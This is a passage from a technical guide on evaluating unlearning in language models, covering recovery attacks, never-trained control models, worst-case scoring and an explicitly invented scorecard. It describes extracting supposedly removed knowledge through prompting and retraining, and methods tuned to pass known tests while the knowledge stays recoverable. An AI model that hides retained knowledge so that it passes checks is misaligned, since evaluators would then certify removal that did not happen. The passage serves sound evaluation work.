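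An unlearning evaluation should include at least some facts learned in pretraining, because Deeb and Roger's results with random birthdays suggest that recently added facts can be much easier to remove. It should also include invented facts, because a model never trained on them is easy to obtain for comparison, and it should report results for the two kinds separately.

The evaluator should test each fact in several formats, including lettered options, answer texts and free writing, with at least one format that was not used in the unlearning. The evaluator should also put the original and never-trained models through the same procedures as the unlearned model, including any rounding, prefix or retraining.

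Every recovery test also needs a stated injection budget, meaning a limit on how much help it may supply. Diamant and colleagues had one language model write prompts to extract answers from another, but the attacking model sometimes wrote the answer into its introduction. After they fixed that, it still gave indirect clues, so they dropped the attack. An evaluator can list the texts, questions, training steps and learning rates in advance, and can also limit the test's effect, for example by counting a test only if it raises the never-trained model's score by no more than five points.

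An evaluation should report utility separately from removal. K-Bench multiplies forgetting, retained knowledge and the agent's stability into one score. On Llama, that score was 0.67 for the never-trained model and 0.76 for FLAT, one of twenty published methods in the comparison. A method can't be better at removal than a model that never had the data, so the score must be measuring something other than removal. The never-trained model also gets only 0.58 out of 1 in OpenUnlearning's ranking, because the forgetting part of that score rewards a model for falling below the never-trained one.

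An evaluation should measure utility relative to the original model, not against a fixed threshold. Yu and colleagues count an agent as collapsed when it fails in at least half its runs, and by that rule 16 of the 20 methods made the Llama agent collapse. But that agent already failed in about half its runs before unlearning, and one method was counted as causing collapse after raising the failure rate by only 2.5 points. On Qwen3.5-9B, whose agent was more reliable to begin with, only five methods caused collapse. A different method ranked first on each of the three base models.

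### When no never-trained model exists

For facts from pretraining, a developer usually can't produce the ideal control. Yoon and colleagues suggest substituting either the last version of the model saved before the forget set entered training or a model retrained at a smaller scale, and stating what the substitute leaves out. For hazardous biology, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could be the substitute, although their filter also removed harmless background.

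Another option is to write questions in the same format about events after the model's training ended. The model can't know these answers, so any improvement after retraining comes from the format, the options or inference. This measures how much a model gains from the test itself, but not how well a model without the removed facts would have guessed them from related knowledge.

If the never-trained score $N$ is uncertain, the evaluator can report the recovery fraction over a range of plausible values. As long as the unlearned model scores below the original, raising $N$ lowers the fraction. For RMU on hazardous biology, the fraction stayed high for every plausible $N$, so the missing control didn't change the conclusion. For NPO, the fraction varied too widely to support a conclusion. Without a control, a developer can still test resistance to recovery at a stated level of effort, but has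 no basis for claiming that the unlearned model is equivalent to one never trained on the material.

### Choices that change the score

A malicious user needs only one attack that works, so for misuse the worst result matters more than the average. The three attacks brought Llama with SimNPO to 60.1%, 24.7% and 24.7%. The average is only 36.5%, even though one attack achieved a nearly complete recovery. The worst case should also include the plain question. Zephyr with SimNPO scored 45.6% on direct biology questions and 41.4% under the "strongest" attack, so its worst-case score should be 45.6%.

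However, the highest of many noisy scores is biased upwards. On 100 four-option questions, a guessing model's score has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. If an evaluator tries ten attacks that do nothing, the best will score, on average, almost 7 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Choosing the attack on half the questions and scoring it on the other half removes this bias.

The evaluator also has to decide whether "worst" applies to a whole test or to each question. K-Bench counts a question as leaked if the secret appears in any of the six places, which is reasonable for a home address that nobody would guess. The same rule would badly overstate leakage on four-option questions, because a model that guesses independently five times gets at least one correct answer on $1 - 0.75^5 = 76\%$ of them.

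For retraining, a curve of accuracy against the number of steps is more useful than a single point. Plotting it for the unlearned, never-trained and original models lets readers compare them at whatever amount of retraining matters to them. The curve also protects against a badly chosen stopping point, such as the 1,600 steps after which Hu and colleagues' model no longer produced the name Hermione.

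Most evaluations, including K-Bench, record only the model's most likely answer. If the removed answer has a probability of 1%, it will never appear in such a test, but someone who samples 100 answers has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. A claim that the model no longer gives the answer should rest on many samples or on the answer's probability. Evaluators should sample the never-trained model the same number of times, because it will sometimes give the right answer by luck.

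Error bars should reflect every source of randomness. Yu and colleagues resample questions to get 95% intervals, compare models on the same questions, and correct for the number of comparisons. Diamant and colleagues give no intervals in their tables, though with 100 boundary questions a score near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. Resampling accounts only for the choice of questions, but unlearning and retraining are also partly random, so the evaluator should repeat both with different seeds.

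### An invented scorecard

In this invented example, an evaluator has 600 independent four-option questions about facts that a model was supposed to forget. The evaluator asks them of the original model, the unlearned model, and a model never trained on those facts. The evaluator then retrains all three on other removed facts that don't imply the tested ones, and asks the questions again.

| Test | Unlearned | Never-trained | Original | Recovery fraction |
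|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 29% | 30% | 64% | −0.03 |
| After retraining on independent facts | 58% | 33% | 65% | 0.78 |

If the sampling of 600 questions is the only source of error, the 95% interval is about −0.18 to 0.12 for the first fraction and about 0.62 to 0.94 for the second.

In the one format tested, the unlearned model does no better than a model that never learned the facts, which is consistent with the claim that it does not reveal them in ordinary use. Before making that claim about a product, the developer would still need to test free writing, other wordings and repeated sampling.

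The unlearned knowledge can be recovered with this level of effort. Users who can only send prompts might not be able to recover it, but the evaluator hasn't tested that.

Equivalence fails too, even though the two models appear to match perfectly in the first row. If they came from the same distribution of weights, the same retraining would produce the same distribution of scores. The 25-point gap is about nine times what chance in the choice of questions would normally produce.

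The claim that no information is left also fails. Retraining on the same text raised the never-trained model's score by 3 points and the unlearned model's by 29, so most of the larger gain must come from something that only the unlearned model's weights contained.

If the second row had instead been 34%, 33% and 65%, the fraction would have been 0.03. The first three claims would have passed this test, though it would have shown resistance only to the effort used. The fourth would have remained unproven, because someone else might know a better way to get the facts out.

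### Methods tuned to known tests

Developers can train against a recovery test once it is public, as Wang, Deng and colleagues do by simulating rounding during unlearning. A better score may then mean little, as Song and colleagues found when they trained models against their own readout. The scorecard has the same weakness, because a developer who knows that the second row will use multiple-choice questions could block recovery through those questions but leave it possible by other means, as happened with the layered models that recovered only from plain text.

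An independent evaluator can withhold some tests until the developer has submitted the final model. Withholding new questions shows whether the developer suppressed a particular list of items. Withholding whole types of attack is a better check, because it shows whether resistance to retraining on questions carries over to, say, retraining on articles in another language. The evaluator should know how the unlearning method works in order to aim the hidden attacks at its likely weak points.

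Other researchers can't check a hidden test for leaked answers, and developers can learn a little about its contents from every published result. Evaluators can limit both problems by publishing each test when they retire it and replacing it with a new one.

Evaluators can also measure how often their hidden tests miss stored facts by running them on models whose weights are known to contain the answers. Deeb and Roger built one such model by hiding birthdays behind later layers. If a set of tests exposes the stored facts in all of 20 such models, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to facts hidden in the ways the evaluators tried, and a developer's method may hide them in a different way.
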